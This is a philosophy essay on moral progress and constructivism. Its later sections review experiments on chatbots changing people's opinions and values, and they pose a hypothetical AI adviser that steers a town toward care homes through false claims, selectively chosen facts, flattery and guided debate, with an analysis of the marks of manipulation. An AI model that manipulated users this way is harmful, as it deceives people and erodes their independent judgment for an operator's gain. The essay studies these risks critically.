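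The verdict on Korsgaard is more surprising, since her theory seems to distinguish abolition from restoration. If valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity, abolition brought people closer to their own commitments and restoration took them further away. But the argument works only if Korsgaard can show that valuing my own humanity commits me to valuing yours. It also makes improvement mostly a matter of noticing an existing commitment, and explains less about how people become able to notice it.

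Bagnoli thinks practical reflection requires relating to others as equals, so her theory explains more about how people improve. On the free island, a planter's granddaughter may have to justify herself to a slave's grandson, and she may learn something from his answer. On the slave island, no planter ever has to do this. This difference favours the free island. But the planters will ask why they should want to learn from slaves, and Bagnoli faces the same dilemma about conditions on reflection as other constructivists.

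### Reason and moral truth as things people build

O'Neill's work suggests a reason to give later standpoints more weight in some cases. In *Constructions of Reason* (1989), she reads Kant as denying that people begin with a finished set of standards for reasoning. Like builders with limited materials who have to agree on a house they can all live in, they work out standards together and keep those that survive criticism. The standards gain authority as they survive further challenges.

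Slaveholding societies have often tried to prevent such criticism. From 1836 to 1844 the American House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, and several southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. The free island has no need to silence anyone who defends slavery, so its opinion has survived challenges that the slave island's has never faced. If the slaves accept their position only because nobody has let them hear an argument against it, O'Neill can say that their agreement isn't the result of criticism. But if they can read, argue and meet freely, and they still accept slavery, her test gives us much less to say against their agreement.

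Henry Richardson thinks moral truths themselves can change. In *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018), he argues that existing morality leaves some questions open and that people can settle them by introducing new norms. People who owe something to each other work out what it requires, others take up their solution, and eventually the moral community, which includes all persons, may ratify it. For example, it may once have been unclear how much a doctor had to tell a patient before operating. If doctors and patients worked out the practice of informed consent and everyone else came to accept it, the doctor's duty may have become more definite.

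On this view, we can distinguish a new moral truth from a new opinion. Restoring slavery wouldn't settle an open question, because slavery violates norms that morality already includes, and the slaves belong to the community that would have to ratify its return. Richardson's account therefore clearly favours the free island. But it starts with some moral truths and a community of all persons, so a thoroughgoing constructivist can't adopt it without explaining where these come from. It also fits abolition less well than it fits informed consent, since most people think slavery was wrong before anyone agreed to end it.

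### Does morality have a job to do?

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) tries to explain moral progress without appealing to moral truths. Kitcher thinks our ancestors were altruistic enough to live together in small groups, but not enough to keep some from exploiting others. He calls such cases altruism failures and argues that morality began as a remedy for them. People learned to follow rules that made them behave more as an altruist would, and different groups tried different rules. Later moralities improved partly by protecting more people. They also took on new functions, such as guiding people whose own desires had multiplied and come into conflict. Kitcher thinks we can recognize some of these changes as progressive without calling the later rules truer.

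Slavery looks like an altruism failure on an enormous scale, so on this account abolition was progress and restoration was a step back. But that verdict depends on whose conflicts morality is supposed to remedy, and knowing that its function is to remedy conflicts doesn't settle this. If its job is to let a group live together without destructive conflict, morality may do this better on the slave island than on the free island, where people strike and riot.

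Kitcher replies that the function of ethics supports an ideal of deliberation that is sensitive to everyone's desires. But the functional test was attractive because, as Musschenga and Meynen point out, it seemed not to rely on moral beliefs. The planters could agree with everything Kitcher says about our ancestors and still reject his ideal.

Kitcher's later account defines progress by a conversation instead of a function. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) interprets the account by analogy with Rawls's fair bets, so that a change is progressive solely because of the procedure that produces it. Everyone the change might affect takes part, has the relevant facts, sympathizes with the others, and regards them as equals. When someone raises a complaint and the others agree that it is urgent, the group looks for a response that everyone would endorse. In Kitcher's words, progress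 "happens when justification sticks", meaning that people would keep the change however long they continued this kind of conversation. So lasting two hundred years isn't enough to make a change progressive.

Slaveholders could never have justified slavery in a conversation like this, because the slaves would have taken part as equals. But the planters don't accept that slaves should be included as equals. Kitcher thinks we learn what the ideal conversation is like by studying the clearest examples of moral progress, including abolition and the movements for women's and gay rights. If we "focus only on the heroes", he says, an approximation to it will emerge. But the slave island's heroes are the men who restored slavery, and historians there who studied them might conclude that in the ideal conversation wise people decide what is good for everyone else.

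One defence of Kitcher is that some examples are part of what "moral progress" means. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues more generally that if someone called obviously inapplicable changes progressive, we would doubt that they understood the word. This defence seems inadequate for the slave island. Klenk and van de Poel discuss R. M. Hare's example of a missionary among cannibals who use "good" as a general term of praise and apply it to brutal people. The missionary and the cannibals aren't talking past each other, although they apply the word to very different people. Similarly, the islanders seem to understand the word "progress" but disagree with us about which changes count as progress.

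Even if we accept Kitcher's conversation, people may not complain about treatment they have learned to accept. He calls this false consciousness, and his main example is the restriction of women's roles. If women don't protest, sympathetic men may sincerely conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time even when nobody challenges them. Such reviews would help on the slave island if the slaves would want other lives once offered a choice. If they wouldn't, the reviews might only confirm that everybody is content.

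### Defending a change to the people who lived through it

Perhaps we should judge a change by whether people could defend it using values they already had. Catherine Wilson argued in 2010 that there can be moral progress without moral realism, and compared moral progress to progress in science. When chemists gave up the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, supporters of the new theory could appeal to experiments that their opponents also took seriously. Moral reformers can sometimes appeal in a similar way to values their opponents already hold.

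Many people in Britain already thought it wrong to torment innocent people for small pleasures, but they hadn't applied this to the sugar in their tea. After Parliament rejected a bill against the slave trade in 1791, campaigners began to talk about "blood sugar", and at least 300,000 people joined a boycott. The campaigners changed people's minds by connecting a distant cruelty with a daily habit.

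Rahel Jaeggi, a German critical theorist, gives a similar account in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014). She treats ways of living as attempts to solve problems, and she thinks they can fail by their own standards. A change is progress if people learn from such a failure, and regress if something prevents them from learning. We can apply this test just by looking at how people got from one way of living to the next, without knowing where history is heading.

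The planters might say they learned from their eight years without slavery that free workers won't cut enough cane, but they also had to ignore what other people had learned. By 1802 thousands of people in the French colony of Guadeloupe had been both slaves and free. When Napoleon's troops arrived, an officer named Louis Delgrès led a revolt against them, and he and several hundred others blew themselves up rather than surrender.

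So it seems nobody could have defended the restoration to the people who had lived without slavery. But nobody could have defended abolition to many of the planters either, and when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million in compensation. Slaves far outnumbered owners, but counting people isn't a good way to settle the matter. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, cites a 2020 Pew survey in which 94 per cent of people in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, but only 7 per cent in Nigeria did. A Nigerian law protecting gay people from violence and prison would probably be progress even if most Nigerians rejected it.

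It is better to ask why people object. A freed slave who fought the restoration of slavery knew what it was like to be enslaved and to be free, while a planter who fought abolition knew only what it was like to own slaves, and he often had false beliefs about the people he owned. This difference holds whichever of them we sympathize with.

However, this gives us more to say about 1802 than about today. Two hundred years later, nobody on the slave island remembers being free, and the islanders can honestly say that their values make sense to them. We could insist that the restoration was wrong because nobody could have defended it to the freed slaves, and that later approval doesn't change this. But that would impose a historical condition again, and the young Klansman could use the same condition against the change that made him decent.

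### Slavery and the evidence for it

Buchanan and Powell give a provisional account of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They list several kinds, such as following valid moral norms better and acting from better motives, and expect people to revise the list. Every earlier generation has made moral mistakes, and there is no reason to think ours is the exception. They think this warning applies to constructivists at least as much as to realists. If valid norms are those an ideal procedure would produce, we can only estimate what they are, because nobody reasons in ideal conditions.

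This helps with the symmetry problem, since a constructivist can treat each island's opinion of itself as an estimate and ask which is more reliable. Buchanan and Powell think moral judgments are more reliable when people have good information, hear from those who disagree with them, and deal with one another as equals. Extreme inequality can make even kind people unable to see what they are doing. They cite a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted, in which an aristocratic Frenchwoman writes like a thoughtful grandmother and then casually mentions a protest against taxes in a nearby village. She thought the authorities had set a fine example by breaking its leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others.

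Inequality can also produce false evidence that seems to justify it. If a society keeps a group out of school and gives its members only menial work, they will have little chance to show what they can do, and everyone will meet plenty of people who seem to confirm that the group is incapable of anything else.

This is the best answer to the symmetry problem that doesn't assume realism. Restoring slavery destroys some of the evidence that could show the planters they are wrong, and abolishing it makes that evidence available. Buchanan and Powell conclude that we are best placed to judge whether equal rights are progress once people already have some of them. Planters who suspect that this conclusion is too convenient for the free island can examine the evidence without first accepting equality, by opening a school for slaves and seeing whether the children learn to read.

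The Blog of the APA describes a similar argument by Nicholas Smyth. The World Values Survey has questioned people in almost a hundred countries over forty years, and in nearly all of them support has grown for what researchers call emancipative values, including freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance. A country's wealth, its education and how well its people can communicate predict support for these values better than its religion or location does. Smyth argues that we wouldn't expect poverty, ignorance and isolation to help people make discoveries in mathematics or science, so it would be strange if they helped people form justified moral judgments.

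A realist can say that better conditions help people find the truth, while a constructivist has to say that they bring people closer to finishing the scrutiny of their values. The constructivist's claim is plausible for education, since educated people often know more facts and have heard more objections, but less plausible for wealth. People with more money may value free choice more because they have more options, which explains their opinion without giving anyone a reason to share it.

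Not all slaveholders need false beliefs, either. The Romans enslaved prisoners of war, relied on Greek slaves to teach their sons and treat their illnesses, and often made freed slaves citizens. One of their jurists called slavery contrary to nature. If the planters thought slaves unlucky rather than inferior, a school for slaves might not change their minds, and correcting their factual mistakes would do little to turn them against slavery.

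Buchanan and Powell could still object that the island excludes people, since they regard the growth of more inclusive moralities as a particularly important kind of progress. Many writers also describe progress as an expanding circle of moral concern. But the planters think the circle was too wide in 1794. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* grants that the expanding circle is historically very important but argues that it is a seriously incomplete picture of progress.

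Other measures defined without reference to any particular moral view can even favour the slave island. Musschenga and Meynen describe a proposal by Stan Godlovitch, on which morality also progresses when it imposes more obligations and enforces them more strictly. A slave code can do both, by creating new duties of obedience and supervision and allowing no excuses. They also discuss measuring progress by how closely people's behaviour matches their moral beliefs. A planter who owns slaves and approves of slavery scores higher on this measure than an Englishman who condemns slavery but buys the sugar it produces. If we think the number of people morality protects matters more than these measures, that is probably because we already care about the people left out.

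### Do we need moral facts to explain progress?

Michael Huemer thinks the history of moral change is evidence for moral realism. As *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress* reports his argument, attitudes to slavery, war, torture, women's suffrage and colonization have changed in the same direction for centuries, in almost every country. The trend fits a broadly liberal morality that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence. "This is not a random walk", Huemer writes, and he thinks the trend needs an explanation.

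Huemer's explanation is that some people are less biased than others and better at grasping moral truths by intuition. Reformers tend to be more rational than ordinary people, so they often gain influence. They can't move society far from its current opinions, but each reform makes the next one easier. So people gradually converge on the moral truth, much as they do on the truth in science, even though moral truths don't cause anything. If Huemer is right, the free island was following the truth and the slave island lost track of it.

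Leffler accepts that moral progress has occurred and uses it to argue against Huemer's kind of realism. His version of Street's dilemma replaces natural selection with social influences such as friends, allies and public opinion, which can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones. A realist who says that these influences nonetheless led people to the moral facts has to explain how, and Leffler thinks any such explanation will be worse than the ordinary ones from social science. For example, growing trade between countries may lead people to think better of foreigners and fight them less. This explanation doesn't require a special faculty for detecting facts that have no effects. *Moral Teleology* also explains moral improvement naturalistically, arguing that cultural evolution can account for many welcome changes.

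Leffler's reply works against the claim that only independent facts can explain progress. Huemer's evidence is also less one-sided than it looks. The historian Seymour Drescher called slavery "the perennial institution" because it lasted for millennia, and a philosopher in 1700 who relied on worldwide agreement would have had a good case that it was acceptable. Huemer could answer that the earlier agreement reflected the interests of powerful people, while the later changes went against them. This is a good answer, but a constructivist can also give it, because it explains why the earlier agreement is less trustworthy without appealing to independent moral facts.

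But Leffler doesn't solve the symmetry problem. He takes it as given that there has been some moral progress, and a philosopher on the slave island could likewise take it as given that the restoration was progress. He also says his argument supports only views, such as Kantian constructivism, on which some moral truths hold for everyone. He thinks extreme relativism can't explain progress at all. Greif classifies Street's theory as individual relativism, so if he is right, Leffler's argument may not help her.

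If there are moral facts of the kind Huemer believes in, they determine which island is right, but realism doesn't give the islanders a new way to find out. Each island can have its own realists, who are sure that their reformers had the better intuitions. To show that one group is biased, the realists would need to appeal to the same evidence as everyone else, such as censorship, false beliefs about slaves, and what freed people said about slavery.

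Humean constructivists can also use this evidence, and it is enough to explain why real societies that restored slavery went wrong. Many of their members had false beliefs, and their slaves had reasons of their own to resist. If everyone on the slave island knows the facts, has heard the objections, and accepts slavery, a Humean can call the restoration a change for the worse by her own values. But on her theory, the islanders are not mistaken when they call it progress.

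## Can AI systems change what a public values?

The people on the two islands got their values from laws, schools and one another. Many people now also talk over their decisions with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use large language models trained on enormous quantities of text. If these conversations changed what people care about, they might eventually produce an AI-shaped public, a population that formed many of its values through its dealings with AI systems. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots can change people's opinions, but much less that they can change people's values.

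### Opinions, actions and values

Suppose Hana opposes a tax on sugary drinks and discusses it with a chatbot. If she comes to support the tax, she has changed her opinion on one issue. If she signs a petition for it, her behaviour has changed. If she comes to think that people's health matters more than their freedom to choose, she has changed her values, and she will probably change her views on alcohol and seat belt laws too.

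Any of these changes can happen without the others. If the chatbot tells Hana that a similar tax reduced tooth decay in children, she may support the tax because she has always cared about children's health. On Street's theory, she would be applying her old values to a new fact, or to a falsehood if the chatbot was wrong. If she already supported the tax, she might sign the petition only because this was the first time anyone had asked her. So measuring opinions or behaviour in an experiment isn't enough to show whether values have changed.

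### Arguing with champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win cash prizes.

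The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards their side than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how quickly they could supply information. They wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

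Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which claims were inaccurate. This suggests that many participants changed their opinions as Hana might, by applying values they already had to new information, some of it false.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

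The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on what they gave.

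People can also act differently without changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of their two studies, a conversation of about seven minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the versions of the AI system that most increased support for a petition didn't get the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. So many of the signers were probably acting on values they already held.

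### Changing moral judgments

Some experiments come closer to measuring values by asking people what is right or wrong. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules, such as a rule against killing innocent people, and another that reasoned from which choice would have the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them on their own.

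In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it wouldn't. Someone who rejects the act in both cases seems to be following a rule, while someone who rejects it only when it does too little good seems to be weighing outcomes. Comparing the answers let the researchers estimate the strength of each tendency separately. Each chatbot strengthened the tendency that matched its reasoning. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed on each tendency by almost one standard deviation. Two weeks later, they still differed by half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

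Lyu and colleagues take this to show that people had internalized the chatbots' moral principles. But the final test used only dilemmas the participants had already discussed, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. The study also had no group that judged the dilemmas without talking to a chatbot, though this matters less because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random and the two groups moved in different directions.

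A second study, of 274 Americans, did include such a group. It also asked about eleven new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on gun ownership, which the chatbots hadn't been set up to discuss. According to the study's statistical analysis, the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of them by strengthening their tendency to follow rules. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. If the analysis is right, the conversations changed how people thought about other questions, as a change in values would. But participants rated the policies straight after the dilemmas, so we don't know whether the wider effect lasted.

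Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. The ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 after two weeks. The ratings it tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 after two weeks. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than another that made neutral conversation, so they probably didn't notice that it was trying to influence them.

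The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once often give a milder one the next time, so some of the movement could have happened without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. The title still overstates what they measured. Someone who becomes more lenient about the manager may have thought of an excuse for him without caring any less about fairness. The participants also didn't consistently change their minds about how severely such people deserved punishment.

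Other researchers have used the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their answer after reading an AI system's argument against it, though the experiment didn't test whether a person's argument would have worked as well. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people even when it came with no argument. These results may reflect people's uncertainty about strange emergencies more than a willingness to give up their values.

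### Measuring values directly

Psychologists often describe values as goals that guide a person across many situations, and they measure how much each matters to her compared with the others. Nadia's ranking of her mother above her debts is a value in this sense. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured such priorities in 200 American adults in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. Participants read about a real person's dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and wrote advice. They then said how much they resembled people who cared about things such as success, independence, tradition and helping others.

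Everyone did this three times, with a different dilemma each time. For the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the others read a fixed AI-generated text about the same dilemma. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think and never to recommend an action or promote a value. Even so, people who talked to any of the three put more weight on personal goals, especially success and status, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the shift had almost disappeared.

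Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities active while someone makes a particular decision from that person's underlying ranking of priorities, which usually changes over years. They found a change only in the active priorities. The experiment also had no human conversation partners, and perhaps talking to a sympathetic friend about the job offer would have had the same effect.

But the result matters for whether AI could change a public's values, because nobody was trying to persuade anyone. A population's values would change most if its members all moved the same way, and three companies' products moved people in the same direction. The participants' values didn't become measurably more alike, though. People can shift in the same direction and still disagree as much as before.

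### Is the public's thinking narrowing?

Developers train AI systems partly on what users write, and the systems' answers influence users in turn. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could reduce the diversity of people's beliefs and leave a population stuck with false ones.

In one mathematical model, an AI system and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user collects evidence and also learns from the AI system, which learns from all the users. The users treat its estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI system then learns from their exaggerated confidence and passes it on. Suppose there are *n* users, the AI system gives each user's belief a weight of *a*, and each user gives its belief a weight of *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. If *n* × *a*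 × *b* is greater than 1, the group almost certainly never settles on the truth, however much evidence it collects. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1.

The model assumes that users never talk to one another. It also assumes there is an independent truth to miss, so a constructivist couldn't apply it directly to people's basic values.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over a year. They picked out the concepts in users' messages that concerned morality, politics or religion, and measured the diversity of these concepts by how closely related they were. They had enough data to test three switches to a newer version of a model, and the trend in diversity turned downward at each one.

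The overall picture is less clear. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the less capable GPT-3.5. The researchers also tracked the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the drops didn't just reflect a change in who used the site. All six measures showed declines, but only two of these were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

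Their method assumes that other influences change gradually, so a sudden change at a switch must come from the new version. But an election might have started that week, or the new version might have been better at some task and attracted people who wanted help with it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't exclude every alternative and call their evidence preliminary.

Even if the new versions did cause the drops, the study measured which concepts came up in messages, not what users thought of them. Someone arguing for abortion and someone arguing against it mention the same concept. If hundreds of students ask for help with the same essay on euthanasia, measured diversity falls even if none of them has changed their mind.

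### What nobody has measured yet

According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. With so many people, even small effects could matter if they accumulate. But the figure includes people who only use it for tasks such as finding a recipe, and nobody knows whether the effects accumulate. In the experiments with debaters, opinions mostly drifted back within ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the change.

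We have the least evidence for the change that would matter most to a constructivist, a lasting change in values. The longest follow-up concerned opinions about policies. Changes in moral judgments lasted two weeks, and the shift in value priorities didn't outlast a session of about half an hour. These experiments also don't show whether people would still endorse a changed value after hearing the other side or learning where the change came from. Rahman and colleagues revealed the purpose of their study only after the last questionnaire, so we don't know whether participants would have rejected the shift if they had known about it.

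A better study would last years. Researchers would ask people about dilemmas they had never discussed with a chatbot, then check whether they stood by their answers after learning how the chatbot might have influenced them. The study would also need a comparison group, because people's values were changing before chatbots existed. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters what a chatbot tells randomly chosen users, and think AI companies could run larger trials of their own.

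Even this would work best for adults, whose values researchers can record before the study begins. A child who has talked to chatbots since she learned to speak may be more like Ilya, who had hardly any values before his schools began to teach him, so researchers would have no earlier values to compare with hers.

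## If AI shaped a public's values, can its endorsement make them correct?

Nobody has followed a whole public long enough to see AI systems permanently change its values, so we have to imagine a case. Larkham is an invented town of nine thousand people. Ten years ago, most of them thought that grown children should look after their ageing parents. Then the company that owns the town's two care homes gave every household an AI adviser, and people came to consult it regularly about their work, their marriages and their parents. Most residents now think that institutions should look after ageing parents instead of families. They have debated this several times and always reached the same conclusion.

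Clare is one of the residents who changed her mind. Her father has Parkinson's disease and wants to stay in his own house. Ten years ago she would have moved in with him. She now thinks he belongs in a care home, and she still thinks so whenever she reconsiders it.

The adviser could have brought this about in several ways:

- *Sound arguments.* It told residents how often carers injure their backs, how many daughters give up their jobs, and what trained staff can do for someone with dementia. It also told them what old people lose by leaving home. Residents checked these facts, argued with the adviser, and slowly came round.
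- *False claims.* It told them that people live four years longer in care homes, which isn't true.
- *Selected facts.* Everything it told them was true, but it mentioned every fall in a private house and never mentioned how many people in the care homes were lonely.
- *Flattery and habit.* It gave no reasons. When Clare asked about the care home, it praised her for being realistic and offered her a form it had already filled in. After a few years most families used the homes, and they came to think that this was right.
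- *Guided reflection.* It told no lies, but residents who wondered whether the town had gone wrong took their doubts to the adviser. It listed the arguments, answered the doubts, and chaired the town's debates.

### The verdicts

Humeans, Kantians and realists can each judge whether the town's new value is correct. Someone who accepts a historical condition judges whether the residents' endorsement counts towards making it correct. Williams's test has the narrower use here of deciding whether the company can cite the town's approval to defend its own power.

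| How the town changed | Humean | Kantian | Historical condition | Williams's test | Realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | Correct if it fits the residents' other values | Permissible if parents can refuse | Endorsement counts | Approval counts | Correct if the arguments' moral premises are true |
| False claims | Incorrect if it depends on the claims | Permissible if parents can refuse, but the company wronged the residents | Endorsement doesn't count | Approval doesn't count | Possibly correct, but the endorsement is no evidence |
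| Selected facts | Incorrect if the missing facts would change it | As for false claims | Depends on the condition | Approval doesn't count | Possibly correct, but the endorsement is weak evidence |
| Flattery and habit | Correct if it survives the full facts | As for false claims | Endorsement doesn't count | Approval doesn't count | Possibly correct, but the endorsement is no evidence |
| Guided reflection | Correct if it survives the full facts | As for false claims | Endorsement doesn't count if reflection must be independent | Approval doesn't count | Possibly correct, but the endorsement is weak evidence |

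A Humean constructivist can more easily reject values produced by lies than values produced by flattery. If residents prefer the care homes only because they falsely believe people live longer there, their new value is mistaken, even if nobody in Larkham knows it. The same goes for a value that depends on not knowing facts the adviser left out. But flattery can change someone's values without leaving her with any false beliefs. Clare may know everything about the homes and about her father, and simply give her own life more weight than she used to. *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (Maclure 2020) quotes a passage in which Street accepts that if "mere causes" radically changed a person's attitudes, that person's reasons would change too. So ten years of flattery could make the new value correct for Clare, unless she also cares about making up her own mind and would drop the value on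 learning what the adviser did.

The Kantian gives the same verdict on the value in every case, because Korsgaard's argument doesn't settle who should nurse the old. If the argument works, it does show that Clare's father matters as much as she does, so a family that moved him against his will would be acting wrongly even if sound arguments had persuaded it. For the Kantian, how people came to hold the value matters only as grounds for a complaint against the company, which used the residents' trust to fill its beds.

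People who place historical conditions on endorsement disagree about an adviser that shapes values by selecting which true facts to present. Mele objects to influences that bypass a person's capacities, and an adviser that offers true facts works through those capacities. Someone who also requires that people hear the other side would disqualify the endorsement, but that requirement would also disqualify a lot of ordinary teaching.

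On a strict reading of Williams's test, the company's power produced the town's approval even when the adviser used sound arguments. But those arguments would have persuaded people if a neighbour or a rival company had made them, so the company's power made little difference. If someone challenges the company, it can repeat the arguments and doesn't need to cite the approval.

The realist has to accept the conclusion of a sound argument, because its premises are true. But facts about injuries and jobs don't show on their own what anyone ought to do. One premise has to be a value judgment, perhaps that a daughter's working life matters more than her father's wish to die in his own bed. Even if all the residents accept this premise, the realist can still ask whether it is true.

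### Marks of manipulation

Several of these verdicts assume that the adviser manipulated the residents. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), reviews definitions of manipulation and groups their criteria into incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. If the company rewarded the adviser for filling beds, or just for pleasing residents, the adviser could have learned to steer them without anyone at the company intending it. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, which distinguishes a reliable pattern from an accident. This implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and it doesn't excuse the designers. An influence is covert to the degree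 that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If Clare knows about the influence, the adviser is persuading her if she accepts it and coercing her if she doesn't.

Covertness separates the versions of the Larkham case fairly well. When the adviser used sound arguments, residents could see and answer them, even though the company stood to profit. Selecting facts can be manipulative even if they are all true, as when I tell you about recent crashes to keep you from boarding a plane. Flattery works best on people who don't notice it. The test is harder to apply to guided reflection, since everyone knows that the adviser chairs the debates but not why it treats some doubts as serious and others as nerves. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether, for influence to be covert, someone has to be ignorant of how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or that it is operating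 at all. Very few users understand how these systems decide, so if not knowing that is enough, even very good advice from an AI system is partly covert.

Harm is less useful as a test. To decide whether the adviser harmed the town, we would have to know whether residents are better off with their parents in care homes, which is what the town was debating. We could instead compare Larkham's values with those it would have developed without the adviser. Carroll and colleagues discuss this approach and point out that it relies on a hidden value judgment, because the change people would have gone through anyway may be a bad one. The town might also have changed in much the same way without the adviser, since families in many countries were relying more on professional care long before chatbots existed. Deliberate influence isn't always manipulative either, because people sometimes ask for it,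 as when a student wants software to get her interested in mathematics.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant, during a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. (Two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Value judgments counted as distorted when people handed their moral judgments over to the assistant. Severe cases, in which someone did this systematically, made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In separate data from people who had rated their conversations, those with moderate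 or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trained its AI adviser on approval might therefore push it towards flattery without meaning to.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. But they had to rely on signs within a conversation, such as a user's regret at having listened to the assistant, and they warn that people may never come back to express it. Larkham's residents have no regrets, and this method would miss a case in which an AI system changed someone's values and left her content.

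The study also counts a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's values. In one of its examples, someone who thinks a forest matters comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs first while talking to an AI assistant. The distortion is clear enough on the day of the conversation, but after ten years we would have to decide which values are the person's own, as we did with Nadia.

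### Parents, schools and churches

A defender of Larkham can answer that nobody chooses their starting points. The residents learned their old value, that children should look after their parents, when they were too young to question it. They learned it from their parents, who stood to gain from it, and the schools and the church repeated it. If the adviser's influence disqualifies the new value, it is hard to see why the old one should count.

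One possible difference is that the town's new value came from a single interested source, whereas its children learned their values from thousands of different parents. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that when a few developers nudge a whole population's values, their influence over collective outcomes has "no clear precedent". But in much of medieval Europe, everyone in a village heard the same church, which taught them to pay it a tenth of the harvest. The villagers did have a fairly good idea of who was teaching them and what the doctrine was. The paper also points out that users of AI systems may treat the answers as neutral information and take in values without noticing. This makes the adviser's influence more covert than a sermon, but children also pick up values from their families without noticing.

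A second possible difference is that the adviser moves everyone the same way. National school systems also try to do this, sometimes with good results, since most children now learn that slavery is wrong. But Rahman and colleagues found that people can shift in the same direction without becoming measurably more alike, so such an adviser wouldn't necessarily make a town agree. If everyone does come to agree, what matters is what they agree on and whether anyone is left who could notice a mistake.

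This is a reason to worry about losing rival views. A resident who has never met a family that cares for its own grandmother will find it hard to imagine one that does it well. But conquerors, censors and missionaries destroyed rival views long before there were computers. An AI adviser might even help preserve them by telling people who would otherwise never find out how families in Japan or Ghana care for the old. *The social consequences of AI delegation* acknowledges that AI advice can expose people to alternatives they would not otherwise consider.

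The last candidate is a compromised means of checking one's values. This isn't unique to AI either. Ilya's schools gave him both his reverence and the standards by which he judged it, and a village priest who taught a doctrine might also have heard people's doubts about it in confession. But the priest couldn't talk with every parishioner every evening, and parishioners could discuss what he told them on the way home. Larkham's adviser can talk to all nine thousand residents at once, in private, and shape its answer to each person's doubts. A resident may feel that she has thought the matter through when she has only approved the adviser's summary of it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* similarly argues that people who oversee AI systems need time, information and some reason to contest what the system gives them, as well as the formal power to decide.

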